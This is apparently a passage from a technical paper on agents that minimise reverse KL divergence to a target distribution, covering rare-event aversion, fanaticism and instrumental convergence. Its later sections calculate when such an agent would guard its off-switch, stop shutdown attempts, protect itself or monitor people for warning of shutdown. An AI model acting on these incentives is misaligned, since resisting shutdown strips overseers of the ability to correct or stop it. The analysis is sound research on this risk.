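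The two agents differ more when precautions have side effects. Suppose the agent should also choose left and right equally often, and a precaution that cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent shifts this split to 75:25. For the matching agent, the shift raises the divergence by 0.13 nats and the lower risk reduces it by 0.14, so it takes the precaution. If the risk were already 0.1 per cent, it would reject an equally disruptive precaution that cut the risk to 0.01 per cent, because the lower risk would reduce the divergence by only 0.012 nats. An evidence agent would take both precautions, because left and right have the same target probability and it loses nothing by changing the split.

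### Where the agent stops

The matching agent stops reducing the risk when a reaches d, the target's own rate, whereas an evidence agent stops only at zero. An evidence agent can rarely make an event impossible, so it nearly always has some reason to take another precaution, including when the event is its own shutdown. But this reason becomes very weak as a falls. At a = 10^-9, removing the remaining risk entirely is worth only 2 × 10^-8 nats. An evidence agent would still remove it if nothing else got worse, and a matching agent would not, but a tiny loss elsewhere would deter the evidence agent too.

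If a fell below d, the matching agent would improve its score by letting the event become more likely. With d = 10^-9 this hardly matters, because never producing the event worsens the score by only a billionth of a nat. It matters more when a designer uses past records as the target. If a hospital's records show a complication in 1 per cent of operations, an agent that matches them has a reason to keep the rate at 1 per cent. Eliminating the complication would worsen its score by 0.01 nats. This penalty is small, but nothing offsets it unless the target also includes a preference for fewer complications.

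A matching agent with a free choice of distribution never completely excludes an outcome that its target allows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that maximise reward minus a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof guarantees only that each probability is above zero, and it could be as small as 10^-43.

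The stopping point depends on the weight of the entropy term. Reverse KL weights entropy and log-probability equally. If a designer multiplies the entropy term by w, the agent stops where logit(a) = logit(d)/w. With d = 10^-9, halving the weight moves the stopping point to about 10^-18, and doubling it moves it to about 3 × 10^-5. A weight of zero gives the evidence objective. For ordinary reward maximisation, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so designers have to tune its strength carefully.

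### Entropy from noise and from information

An agent often cannot observe everything that matters to it. Millidge and colleagues show that the entropy term then gives it a reason to seek information. If o stands for its observations and x for the hidden facts behind them, the entropy of the observations has two parts:

H(o) = E[H(o|x)] + I(o; x)

The entropy of the agent's observations is the sum of two parts. The first is noise, the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew x. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about x on average. The agent can therefore raise the entropy by choosing observations that are informative about x. (The printed derivation omits the minus sign from the definition of entropy, so it appears to subtract both parts.)

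An agent that minimises reverse KL over its next observation can raise the entropy of that observation by choosing a noisy source as well as an informative one. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false. The results of a perfect test of that fact and of a fair coin toss each have an entropy of 0.69 nats, but only the test gives information about the fact. If the target gives every result the same probability, the agent has no preference between the test and the coin.

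Active inference avoids this by using a different objective, expected free energy. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes its most common form as the negative of two terms, the average log-probability of the observations under the target and the expected information gain. Substituting the identity above gives:

Expected free energy = KL(q||p) + E[H(o|x)]

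Here q and p are distributions over observations. The added noise term cancels the credit that reverse KL gives for noise, so the agent prefers the test to the coin by 0.69 nats.

This preference for information can outweigh the aversion to a rare event. Suppose the test carries some risk of an event with a target probability of 10^-9, and the target divides the remaining probability equally between "true", "false" and "no test". An agent that minimises expected free energy for this one decision runs the test if the risk is below about 3.4 per cent. An evidence agent would accept no risk, because the test results are no more probable under the target than "no test".

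Wei points out that an ideal reward maximiser that plans several steps ahead already looks for information when it expects to make better decisions later as a result. For such an agent, Millidge and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that information-seeking exploration requires a divergence objective. Nor does the claim in Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), that evidence objectives implicitly minimise information hold for this agent.

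Wei measures the value of information by comparing an ideal agent with a naive one that plans as if it would never learn from future observations. Agents that minimise expected free energy plan the same way as the naive agent, but their bonus for information partly compensates. Wei proves a limit on how much reward they lose relative to the ideal agent. The bonus can also distract an agent from its task, because it rewards information whether or not the agent can use it.

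*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests the bonus at its natural weight of one nat per nat. The test problems range from the Tiger problem, in which an agent can listen at two doors before opening one, to a structural inspection task with over 65,000 states. The untuned bonus did at least as well as planning for reward alone over the same number of steps. This suggests that the bonus does not usually seriously distract agents, at least in simulated problems where information is useful.

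### How much entropy can offset

The upper limit on entropy follows from Gibbs' inequality, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the rule that KL divergence is never negative. Comparing the agent's distribution with the uniform distribution over N outcomes gives:

KL(q||uniform) = log N − H(q) ≥ 0

With N possible outcomes, the entropy term is at most log N nats, which is 2.3 nats for ten outcomes and 13.8 for a million. The penalty for an improbable outcome grows without limit as d, the target's probability for that outcome, approaches zero. Suppose there are two outcomes and the agent cannot reduce the probability of the bad one below 1 per cent. At that rate, the agent's entropy is 0.056 nats, however small d is. The average penalty is 0.207 nats when d is 10^-9, 2.3 nats when d is 10^-100, and 23 nats when d is 10^-1000.

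Entropy can still offset a very large penalty if the target spreads its probability widely. In the earlier example, an ordinary text of 100 words had a penalty of 230 nats. An agent that reproduces the full variety of such texts has an entropy of about 230 nats, so its divergence is close to zero. An agent that always writes the same text has no entropy, so its divergence is 230 nats.

The entropy term removes the extra penalty that comes from dividing an event into many outcomes, but it leaves the penalty for the event as a whole. Suppose the event consists of a million different disasters, each with a target probability of 10^-15. An agent that always produces the same disaster incurs a penalty of 34.5 nats. Choosing one uniformly at random reduces the penalty by 13.8 nats, to 20.7. This equals the penalty for a single outcome with probability 10^-9, the total target probability of the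 million disasters.

### Targets within reach

An agent reaches satiation only if it can match the whole target, and its way of planning may prevent this. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that observe the state of the world directly. Such an agent scores a sequence of actions by the reverse KL between the states it predicts and the target. If the environment is deterministic, each sequence leads to one trajectory, so the entropy is zero and the divergence is −log p(trajectory), where p is the target. An agent that picks the sequence with the lowest divergence then behaves like an evidence agent.

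Millidge and colleagues' explanation of probability matching has the same problem, because they also write their objectives as a choice between action sequences. Under the earlier target of 0.9 and 0.1, always taking the first option has a divergence of 0.105 nats, and always taking the second has a divergence of 2.30 nats. An agent that must choose a single plan therefore always takes the first. To match the target, it has to choose how often to follow each plan.

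For some targets, the entropy term does little to moderate the aversion, even if the agent can match them. Da Costa and colleagues show that minimising reverse KL maximises reward when the target divides all its probability equally among the highest-reward trajectories. A Boltzmann target approaches this form as its temperature falls to zero. In that limit, every other trajectory has a target probability of zero, so giving it any probability incurs an infinite penalty that no amount of entropy can offset.

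Limits on the available policies can also make the entropy term ineffective. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simple text models that could not represent their target lost most of their entropy, although their training objective included a KL penalty. If the environment prevents every policy from reducing the bad event's probability below 1 per cent, the incentive to reduce it never falls below 16.1 nats per unit of probability, and the agent never reaches satiation.

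## Improbable outcomes the agent cannot rule out

The incentive in that example is finite only because the target gives the bad event a probability of 10^-9. A designer may prefer to assign zero probability to an event that should never happen. But if the event sometimes occurs whatever the agent does, reverse KL is infinite for every policy and cannot be used to rank them.

In the earlier example, the agent can only go left or act uniformly, and the target is (0.495, 0.01, 0.495). Suppose that lightning destroys the agent's vehicle in one run out of a million, whatever the agent does. The designer did not think of lightning, so its probability under the target is zero. Each policy's divergence now contains the term 10^-6 × log(10^-6/0), which is infinite. "Always left" still fits the rest of the target better than "uniform", but both divergences are infinite, so they no longer distinguish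 the two policies.

Any positive target probability restores the ranking. If lightning has probability a in the environment and d under the target, the decomposition from the previous section gives:

KL = a ln(a/d) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a) / (1 − d) ) + (1 − a) × KL_rest

Only KL_rest, the divergence when lightning does not strike, depends on the policy.

| Target probability of lightning | Always left (nats) | Uniform (nats) | Difference |
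|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-30 | 0.703 | 0.905 | 0.202 |
| 10^-1,000,000 | 3.006 | 3.208 | 0.202 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | undefined |

If the target probability of lightning is 10^-30, lightning adds 0.000054 nats to both policies' scores. If it is 10^-1,000,000, lightning adds 2.3 nats, more than either policy's other errors, but the agent still makes the same choice because both scores rise equally.

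Reverse KL is finite only if the target gives positive probability to everything that the agent and its environment can produce, a condition called absolute continuity. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of KL divergence. Hafner and colleagues similarly define the actual and target distributions over the same support. For language models, the divergence becomes infinite when a filter sets some texts' target probability to zero, because the models' usual output layer gives every text a positive probability.

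What goes wrong is easiest to see in fully probabilistic design, a branch of control theory in which the designer writes a target for the whole sequence of states and actions. The best policy has an explicit formula:

π(u|x) = π₀(u|x) exp(−ω(u, x)) / γ(x)

Here π₀ is the target's own policy, u an action and x the current state. The cost ω is the divergence between the real and target distributions of the next state, plus the expected cost of what follows. Dividing by γ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If lightning can strike after every action and the target gives it zero probability, ω is infinite for every action. Both the numerator and γ are then zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Every earlier action that might lead to x also has infinite cost, because its cost includes −ln γ(x). Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, describe the solution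 as unique, but they assume that all the integrals exist, which rules this case out.

If only some actions risk an outcome to which the target assigns exactly zero probability, the formula gives those actions zero probability, even if the risk is one in 10^100. If every action carries some risk of such an outcome, the objective is useless.

### When a tiny risk decides

If the agent can fit a lightning rod that removes the risk, the rod improves the score by at most 0.000054 nats when d is 10^-30, so almost any inconvenience outweighs it. For removing a one-in-a-million risk to be worth one nat, the penalty for the outcome has to be 1,000,015 nats, which corresponds to a target probability of about 10^-434,000. The extra 15 nats are needed because the entropy of so rare an event offsets 0.000015 nats of the average penalty.

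No designer would choose a penalty of a million nats for a single event, but repetition can produce one. If an accident leaves the agent stuck in a state that the target rates at 10^-9 per step regardless of history, each step adds 20.7 nats, and the total reaches a million after about 48,000 steps, or a little over 13 hours at one step per second. A one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck for that long adds one nat to the expected penalty. An agent that tosses a coin between left and right loses only 0.69 nats if it gives up going right altogether, so it would abandon half its task to avoid that chance.

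Whether tiny risks dominate therefore depends on the time horizon. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99, which caps the penalty at about 2,070 nats, removing the one-in-a-million risk lowers the expected penalty by only 0.002 nats. A discount factor of 0.99999 raises the cap to about 2.07 million nats, and removing the same risk then lowers the expected penalty by 2.1 nats. Without a discount, an agent with a long enough horizon would accept any fixed loss elsewhere to lower its probability of getting stuck.

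### Gaussian targets and heavy tails

The divergence can be infinite even when the target is never zero. With a Gaussian target, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so its average is infinite if the agent's outcomes have infinite variance.

The entropy term cannot prevent this. Let p be a Gaussian target with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let p₂ be a second Gaussian with the same mean and twice the variance. Writing out the two log-densities gives:

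KL(q||p) = KL(q||p₂) + E_q[(x − μ)²] / (4σ²) − 0.35

KL(q||p₂) is never negative, so an agent within K nats of the target has an average squared deviation of at most 4σ²(K + 0.35). Any agent with a finite divergence from the target therefore has a finite variance.

Suppose the heating system's target is for thermometer readings with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. Suppose also that the thermometer fails once in a million readings and then returns a value drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1°C, which has infinite variance. Every heating policy then has infinite divergence from the target, even one that always keeps the room comfortable. If readings are limited to within a million degrees of 20°C, the faulty ones add an average of 0.32 nats to the divergence. With a limit of a billion degrees, they add 318. A limit chosen for the convenience of the software would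 therefore determine how much the agent values a working thermometer.

### Targets that contain the environment's dynamics

In the lightning example, the target covers where the agent ends up and ignores how the environment works. The calculation changes if the target covers whole trajectories and includes the environment's dynamics, as in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the general version, known as control as inference. With s for states, a for actions and P for the dynamics, the target and the agent's own trajectory distribution are:

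p(τ) = P(s₁) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) × exp( Σ r(s_t, a_t) ) / Z

q(τ) = P(s₁) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) × Π π(a_t|s_t)

As before, the dynamics cancel in the ratio:

log( q(τ) / p(τ) ) = Σ [ log π(a_t|s_t) − r(s_t, a_t) ] + log Z

The target now contains the real probability of lightning, multiplied by the exponential of a reward. As long as the reward is finite, every outcome the environment can produce has a nonzero target probability. If being struck has a reward of −1,000, the one-in-a-million risk adds 0.001 nats to every policy's divergence.

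The cancellation also leaves only the entropy of the agent's actions in the entropy term, so the lightning's randomness no longer counts in the agent's favor. Each equal reduction in risk is then worth the same, all the way down to zero, as it is for an evidence agent. Levine's target avoids infinite divergence, but it also removes the point at which a matching agent stops reducing the risk of a rare event and tolerates what remains.

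Levine stresses that the dynamics terms cancel only if q contains the true dynamics. If the optimiser can choose any trajectory distribution, it can reduce the divergence by changing the dynamics as well as the actions, and so plan as if unlikely disasters would not happen. The value of an action then contains log E[exp(V)] instead of E[V], where V is the value of the next state.

Suppose lightning has a one-in-a-million chance of striking and a value of −3 million, while every other result has a value of zero. The true average is −3. The altered formula gives −0.000001, the small penalty for assuming lightning won't strike, and this would hardly change if lightning were a thousand times worse. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking and warns that it can end disastrously. This is zero-forcing applied to the agent's predictions, and it does not change the real risk. Levine's remedy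 is to hold the dynamics fixed and optimise only the policy.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, also start from a reference distribution that includes the dynamics. They write the divergence from it as a sum of differences between action choices, which is correct if the dynamics stay fixed, except that the sum should not include a discount factor. But their optimal distribution reweights entire trajectories, including the environment's random events, so in a random environment there is generally no policy that can produce it.

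The dynamics also fail to cancel when the agent knows them only approximately. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, consider a target that contains the true dynamics and an agent that predicts with a learned model. They conclude that the remaining term gives the agent a bonus for gaining information about the environment. As they first define it, however, this term is a KL divergence from the model's predictions to the true dynamics. It therefore cannot lower the total, and it is infinite whenever the model gives some probability to a transition that the true dynamics exclude. Their bonus follows if one instead averages over the possible environments and draws each next state from the environment being considered.

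Fully probabilistic design lets the target's dynamics differ from those of the system being controlled, and each action then carries a penalty for the mismatch. Garrabé and Russo used a target from a simulated 0.5 kg pendulum to control a 1 kg pendulum. The controller swung the heavier pendulum upright along a path similar to the lighter one's. The mismatch is harmless if there is enough noise. When both predictions for the next state are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and their means differ by m, the penalty is m²/(2σ²). As the noise disappears, the penalty grows without limit for every action that would make the two pendulums move differently.

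A target over states or observations doesn't include the environment's dynamics, so they don't cancel out of the divergence, and everything the environment does counts toward it. Hafner and colleagues describe such an agent as settling into a niche, a part of its environment that it can inhabit despite disturbances and where its inputs are as predictable as its model allows. For example, a target over states can give the agent a reason to move to a valley where lightning is rarer. Under Levine's target, the agent would move only if the reward function penalized lightning.

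### Dismal theorem, divergent utilities and fanaticism

Economists and philosophers have studied similar problems in expected utility theory, where a sufficiently bad outcome can dominate a decision however improbable it is. Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns a society that has to estimate the variability of its future consumption from limited data. This uncertainty turns a Gaussian forecast into a Student-t distribution, which has much heavier tails. Under a standard utility function, the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite.

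Weitzman's mechanism applies to a matching agent with a Gaussian target, but in a weaker form. Suppose the agent estimates the mean and variance of its outcomes from n observations, with no other information. Its prediction for the next outcome is a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If n is three or less, this distribution has infinite variance, and its divergence from the target is infinite too. With four observations, both are finite. In Weitzman's theorem, no finite amount of data is enough, because the marginal utility of consumption grows exponentially along the forecast's lower tail, while the Gaussian target's penalty grows only quadratically.

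William Nordhaus objected that the theorem depends on a utility function under which the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The same objection applies to a Gaussian target, because the infinite divergence comes from the designer's choice of a target with steeply falling tails. A Cauchy target would give a finite divergence for the same predictions. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that an infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of consumption does not mean that society should sacrifice everything, because the value falls once some consumption is guaranteed. This reply does not help the matching agent, because its total score is infinite, not just the value of a small change.

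De Blanc proved that unbounded utilities can leave expected utility undefined. The probability of a hypothesis falls with its complexity no faster than some computable function, while the utilities that hypotheses can describe grow faster than any computable function. The products of probability and utility therefore do not shrink towards zero, so their sum does not converge. A log-probability reward is unbounded whenever the target gives positive probability to infinitely many outcomes, because those probabilities must shrink towards zero to add up to one. An evidence agent with such a target therefore has the unbounded utility that de Blanc's proof assumes, even if its designer never intended an extreme penalty.

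The argument can fail for a matching agent. One example is a target over the whole numbers from 2 upwards in which n has a probability proportional to 1/(n (ln n)²). These weights have a finite sum, but the average surprisal is infinite. An agent that matches this target therefore has an expected log-probability reward of minus infinity, the worst score an evidence agent can get. Its entropy is also infinite, but the divergence is exactly zero if one averages log(q/p) directly instead of splitting it into two parts. De Blanc's proof covers averages in which each outcome has a fixed utility. It doesn't cover reverse KL, because the penalty for an outcome depends on how often the agent produces it.

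Entropy gives much less protection against a single extreme outcome. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of extreme values decide a choice. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends a version in which, for any certain good and any positive probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Reverse KL has the same property for losses. For any positive risk a that the agent cannot reduce and any finite loss L, the divergence exceeds L once −ln d is greater than about (L + H(a))/a, where H(a) is the entropy of the risk. For a risk of one in a million, entropy accounts for only 15 of the million nats calculated earlier.

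Promises have no comparable power, at least for discrete outcomes, because a log-probability reward cannot exceed zero. An agent that gets an outcome with a target probability of 0.5 can improve its average log-probability by at most 0.69 nats, and a one-in-a-million chance of something better adds at most a millionth of that. Someone trying to manipulate the agent with an incredible story would therefore have to threaten it with an outcome that has an extraordinarily low target probability. If the set of outcomes is finite, the designer can make sure that none has such a low probability.

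Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that theories of how to rank gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. A reckless theory lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide. A timid theory sometimes rejects any gain, however large, to avoid a slight extra risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The argument does not assume expected utility, so it still applies to reverse KL despite the entropy term. Reverse KL is transitive because it assigns each policy a single number, and it is timid about gains and reckless about losses.

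Arguments for fanaticism that assume the independence axiom do not apply to a matching agent. Under this axiom, a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The agent violates it because "always left" and "always right" both have a divergence of 0.70 nats, while a coin toss between them has a divergence of 0.01 nats. For losses, however, the direct calculation above leads to the same conclusion as those arguments without using the axiom.

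### Comparing only what the agent controls

One repair is to leave out the part of the divergence that no policy can change. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) uses to derive its controller, separates it. If y stands for events outside the agent's control and z for everything else, then:

KL( q(y, z) || p(y, z) ) = KL( q(y) || p(y) ) + E_q[ KL( q(z|y) || p(z|y) ) ]

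The first term is the same for every policy, so dropping it doesn't change the agent's choice when the term is finite. When the term is infinite, dropping it lets the agent still rank policies by the second term. A designer can get the same effect by copying the real distribution of y into the target. In the lightning example, "always left" is again ahead by 0.202 nats.

The repair has two weaknesses. First, if the target gives lightning zero probability, p(z|y) is undefined when lightning strikes, so the designer must specify separately what the agent should do afterwards. Second, the repair requires events that the agent cannot influence at all, but nearly every action shifts the odds of nearly every event a little. If one policy has a lightning risk of 10^-6 and another a risk of 0.999 × 10^-6, lightning no longer belongs in y, and with a target probability of zero both policies score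 infinity again.

### Ranking forbidden outcomes first

For such cases, the designer could rank policies by their total probability of forbidden outcomes and use the divergence over the remaining outcomes only to break ties. Finite targets lead to this rule as d approaches zero. If two policies have total forbidden probabilities a₁ and a₂, their divergences differ by (a₁ − a₂) ln(1/d) plus a bounded amount, so the safer policy has the lower divergence when d is small enough.

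This rule always produces a ranking, but it makes the agent fanatical about forbidden outcomes. The agent would give up its entire task to lower a 10^-6 risk of lightning by 10^-20. If the target gave lightning a probability of 10^-30 instead of zero, the same reduction would lower the divergence by only about 5.5 × 10^-19 nats. Options rarely tie exactly on the probability of forbidden outcomes, and errors in estimating that probability are usually much larger than 10^-20, so the agent would base most of its decisions on noise and rarely use the rest of its target.

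A limit on the risk avoids this. Garrabé and Russo's general decision problem includes such a limit, requiring the state to stay inside a chosen set with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each time step. The version they solve explicitly omits this constraint. If ε is above the risk the agent cannot avoid, several policies may qualify, and the divergence can rank them provided it no longer counts forbidden outcomes. If ε is below that risk, no policy qualifies.

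The limit also has to suit the length of the task. A permitted risk of one in a million per step allows a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation over a million independent steps. To keep the total risk over that period to 1 per cent, a designer needs a limit of about 10^-8 per step. Once the risk is below the limit, the constraint gives the agent no reason to reduce it further, and so no reason to seek more control over the source of the danger.

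## Whether the aversion produces self-protection and control-seeking

The standard argument that AI agents will protect themselves comes from Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, keeps its present goal, has more resources and knowledge, and faces fewer threats. The agent therefore has a reason to pursue these things, even if its designer never mentioned them. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

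*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even though money would help with many of his goals, because he also cares about other people and the law. A matching agent faces a similar trade-off. It may lower its divergence by staying switched on, but the target also assigns a probability, and so a penalty, to whatever the agent does to stay on.

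### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the standard argument into theorems about reward maximisers. Their agent moves among finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy for a reward that depends only on the state. They define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. They leave out the reward for the starting state and rescale the total to keep it finite. Suppose rewards are uniformly random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has power 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws.

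The theorems compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end with a ghost catching Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple, and these endings have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best ending is a fruit, which Pac-Man can reach only by surviving.

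Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. If the agent can never leave the shutdown state, and could instead stay in at least two other states, then more permutations favour avoiding shutdown than entering it. A related theorem holds at every discount rate but needs a stricter symmetry, in which the options that follow one action must include a copy, with the states relabelled, of the options that follow another.

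Turner and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Most real tasks are only partly observable, learned policies are rarely optimal, and designers do not choose reward functions at random. Higher power also does not always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, yet it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. They only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and predicts, without proof, that most formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent agent to take over the world.

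### From expected reward to reverse KL

The proofs depend on the value of a policy being linear in how often it visits each state. If staying in one state earns 5 per step and staying in another earns 3, alternating between them averages 4. Alternating can tie for best but can never be the only best policy, so the proofs don't need to include it in the count of an agent's options.

This step fails for reverse KL because the entropy term, unlike the average log-probability, is not linear in q. Suppose the target describes how often the agent should visit each state and gives two states a probability of one half each. Staying in either state then has a divergence of 0.69 nats. Alternating between them, which the proofs leave out, has a divergence of zero and is the only optimal behaviour.

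Turner and Tadepalli show that many agents other than maximisers have the same tendencies. They call a decision-maker retargetable if, whenever its goal leads it to choose from one set of outcomes, some permutation of the goal would lead it to choose from another set instead. The result covers agents that minimise utility, as well as satisficers and quantilisers, two of the earlier remedies for maximisation.

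One of their theorems covers every agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. An agent that minimizes reverse KL does not choose this way. In the earlier example, always going left and tossing a coin between left and right have the same average log-probability but very different divergences.

A more general lemma in their appendix does extend to reverse KL, although they do not derive this result themselves. The lemma requires a choice rule that gives equivalent results when the outcomes and the goal are relabelled together. Reverse KL satisfies this condition because relabelling the outcomes in both p and q only reorders the terms in the sum. The lemma then applies if relabelling also leaves the set of distributions the agent can produce unchanged.

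Suppose an agent can produce any distribution over three outcomes, off, left and right, and its target assigns them the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the agent goes left in most runs or right in most runs, and in the other two it is switched off in most runs. An agent that maximises log-probability always produces the most probable outcome, so it goes left or right in the same four orders and is off in the same two. The matching agent is off in 60, 30 or 10 per cent of runs, depending on the order. Averaged over all six orders, both agents are off a third of the time. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, no outcome would occur in most of the matching agent's runs, and this comparison would show no tendency either way.

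The lemma does not apply if the agent faces a risk of shutdown that it cannot remove. If every policy has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in "off", but some policies never go left, then swapping "off" and "left" changes the set of available distributions. Turner and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with irregular randomness in their setting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies expected-utility maximisers, concludes that results about instrumental convergence predict behaviour better when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The lemma gives reason to expect the same for reverse KL, because an agent with complete control can produce every distribution and the symmetry then holds exactly.

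Thorstad's objections to the counting argument apply to both kinds of agent. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. If agents would enter, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because all of Dreamland is much the same to them, then we learn little about shutdown by counting states. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on permutations of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe.

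When a designer writes a single target, the probability that target gives to the agent being off matters more than the proportion of possible targets that favour survival.

### Guarding an off-switch

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch an agent off at the start of a run, and the agent can lower that chance to 0.1 per cent by guarding the switch. The target gives guarding a probability of 10^-4, a penalty of 9.2 nats, and treats guarding and shutdown as independent. No published paper appears to settle whether a reverse KL agent would guard the switch. The figures here and for the separate drives come from the earlier formulas, not from reported results.

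If shutdown is a single outcome with a target probability of 10^-9, guarding the switch removes 0.14 nats of divergence but adds 9.2, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the agent can randomise, it guards the switch in about 1.15 runs out of 10,000, which is about 15 per cent more often than the target specifies.

Suppose instead that the target gives "off" a probability of 10^-9 at each of 1,000 steps, regardless of history. Staying off for the whole run then has a penalty of about 20,700 nats. Guarding the switch lowers the chance of this by 0.9 percentage points, which reduces the expected penalty by about 187 nats. That is more than the 9.2-nat penalty for guarding, so the agent guards the switch in practically every run. The agent starts to favor guarding when the run is about 50 steps long.

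This result depends on the target penalising guarding only once. If the guarded condition also has a probability of 10^-4 at every step, the penalty for guarding is about 9,200 nats and the agent rejects it again. A longer run makes no difference, because the gain and the penalty grow together.

Finally, suppose the target gives a probability of 0.05 to "switched off at some point and left off". The agent's 1 per cent risk is already below the target's rate, so guarding would worsen its score by 0.02 nats even if guarding had no other downside. The agent therefore has no reason to resist shutdown and a very weak reason to let it happen more often.

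| What the target penalises | Gain from guarding (nats) | Cost of guarding (nats) | Does the agent guard? | Gain without the entropy term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown once, guarding once | 0.14 | 9.2 | No | 0.19 |
| Being off at every step, guarding once | 187 | 9.2 | Yes | 187 |
| Being off and guarding at every step | 187 | 9,200 | No | 187 |
| Shutdown once, with probability 0.05 | −0.02 | 9.2 | No | 0.03 |

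The last column is for an evidence agent, which maximises log-probability alone and makes the same decision as the matching agent in every row. The entropy term reverses the sign of the gain only in the last row, where the evidence agent would guard the switch if guarding were free. The decision in this example depends most on how the target counts shutdown and guarding over time.

The 0.05 target also has to place shutdown at roughly the right time. If it spreads that probability evenly over 1,000 steps, but all real shutdowns happen at the first step, guarding gains 0.04 nats. That gain is too small to justify a penalty of 9.2, but large enough to justify a precaution that the target hardly penalises.

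Two of the refusals in the table also depend on the agent having to decide in advance whether to guard the switch. Suppose instead that it can see someone reaching for the switch, and that guarding then stops nine attempts out of ten. Guarding only during attempts lowers the total divergence from 0.151 to 0.054 nats in the first row and from 207 to about 113 nats in the third, so in both cases the agent would try to stop the attempt even though it would not lock the switch beforehand. With the 0.05 target it would not, because being off has a penalty of only 3.0 nats, less than the penalty for guarding.

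### Self-preservation

An agent may protect itself even if shutdown is not part of its target. The heating system described earlier had a target of 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. If the room settles at 10°C with the same spread when the system is off, each reading adds 50 nats to the divergence, or 50,000 over 1,000 independent readings. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the divergence by about 450 nats, so the system would accept the 9.2-nat penalty for guarding its switch.

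A matching agent would stop taking precautions once the outcome was as unlikely as its target says, which here is a probability of about e^-50,000. No precaution could achieve that, so the stopping point has no practical effect. The system would stop protecting itself if a backup heater could keep the room at 20°C, because its target concerns the room, not the system.

A reward maximiser that values a warm room would reason in the same way. The two agents differ when the target gives shutdown an ordinary probability, because the matching agent then stops reducing the risk of shutdown at a definite level. It can also have a reason to end a run early, if staying on would produce outcomes less probable under the target than shutdown.

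### Gathering information

In the off-switch example, information is useful because it lets the agent guard only when necessary. A reliable warning of each attempt is worth about 0.10 nats in the first row of the table, 9 in the second and 94 in the third. In the second row, the agent would guard even without the warning, so the warning is useful because it avoids most of the penalty for guarding. The warning has no value with the 0.05 target. An agent that refuses to lock its switch might therefore still monitor the people around it, if the target does not make monitoring too improbable.

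An ordinary maximiser values the warning for the same reason. But if its reward function doesn't penalise guarding, it can guard the switch all the time and doesn't need the warning.

A matching agent may also value information for its own sake. Hafner and colleagues show that this happens when the target is a flexible model with hidden variables, such as the parameters of a model of the world. Minimising the divergence then rewards the agent for observations that reveal those variables. This reward shrinks as the agent learns, because later observations reveal less. A maximiser with a fixed reward function does not get this extra reward, although information may help it make better decisions.

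### Acquiring resources

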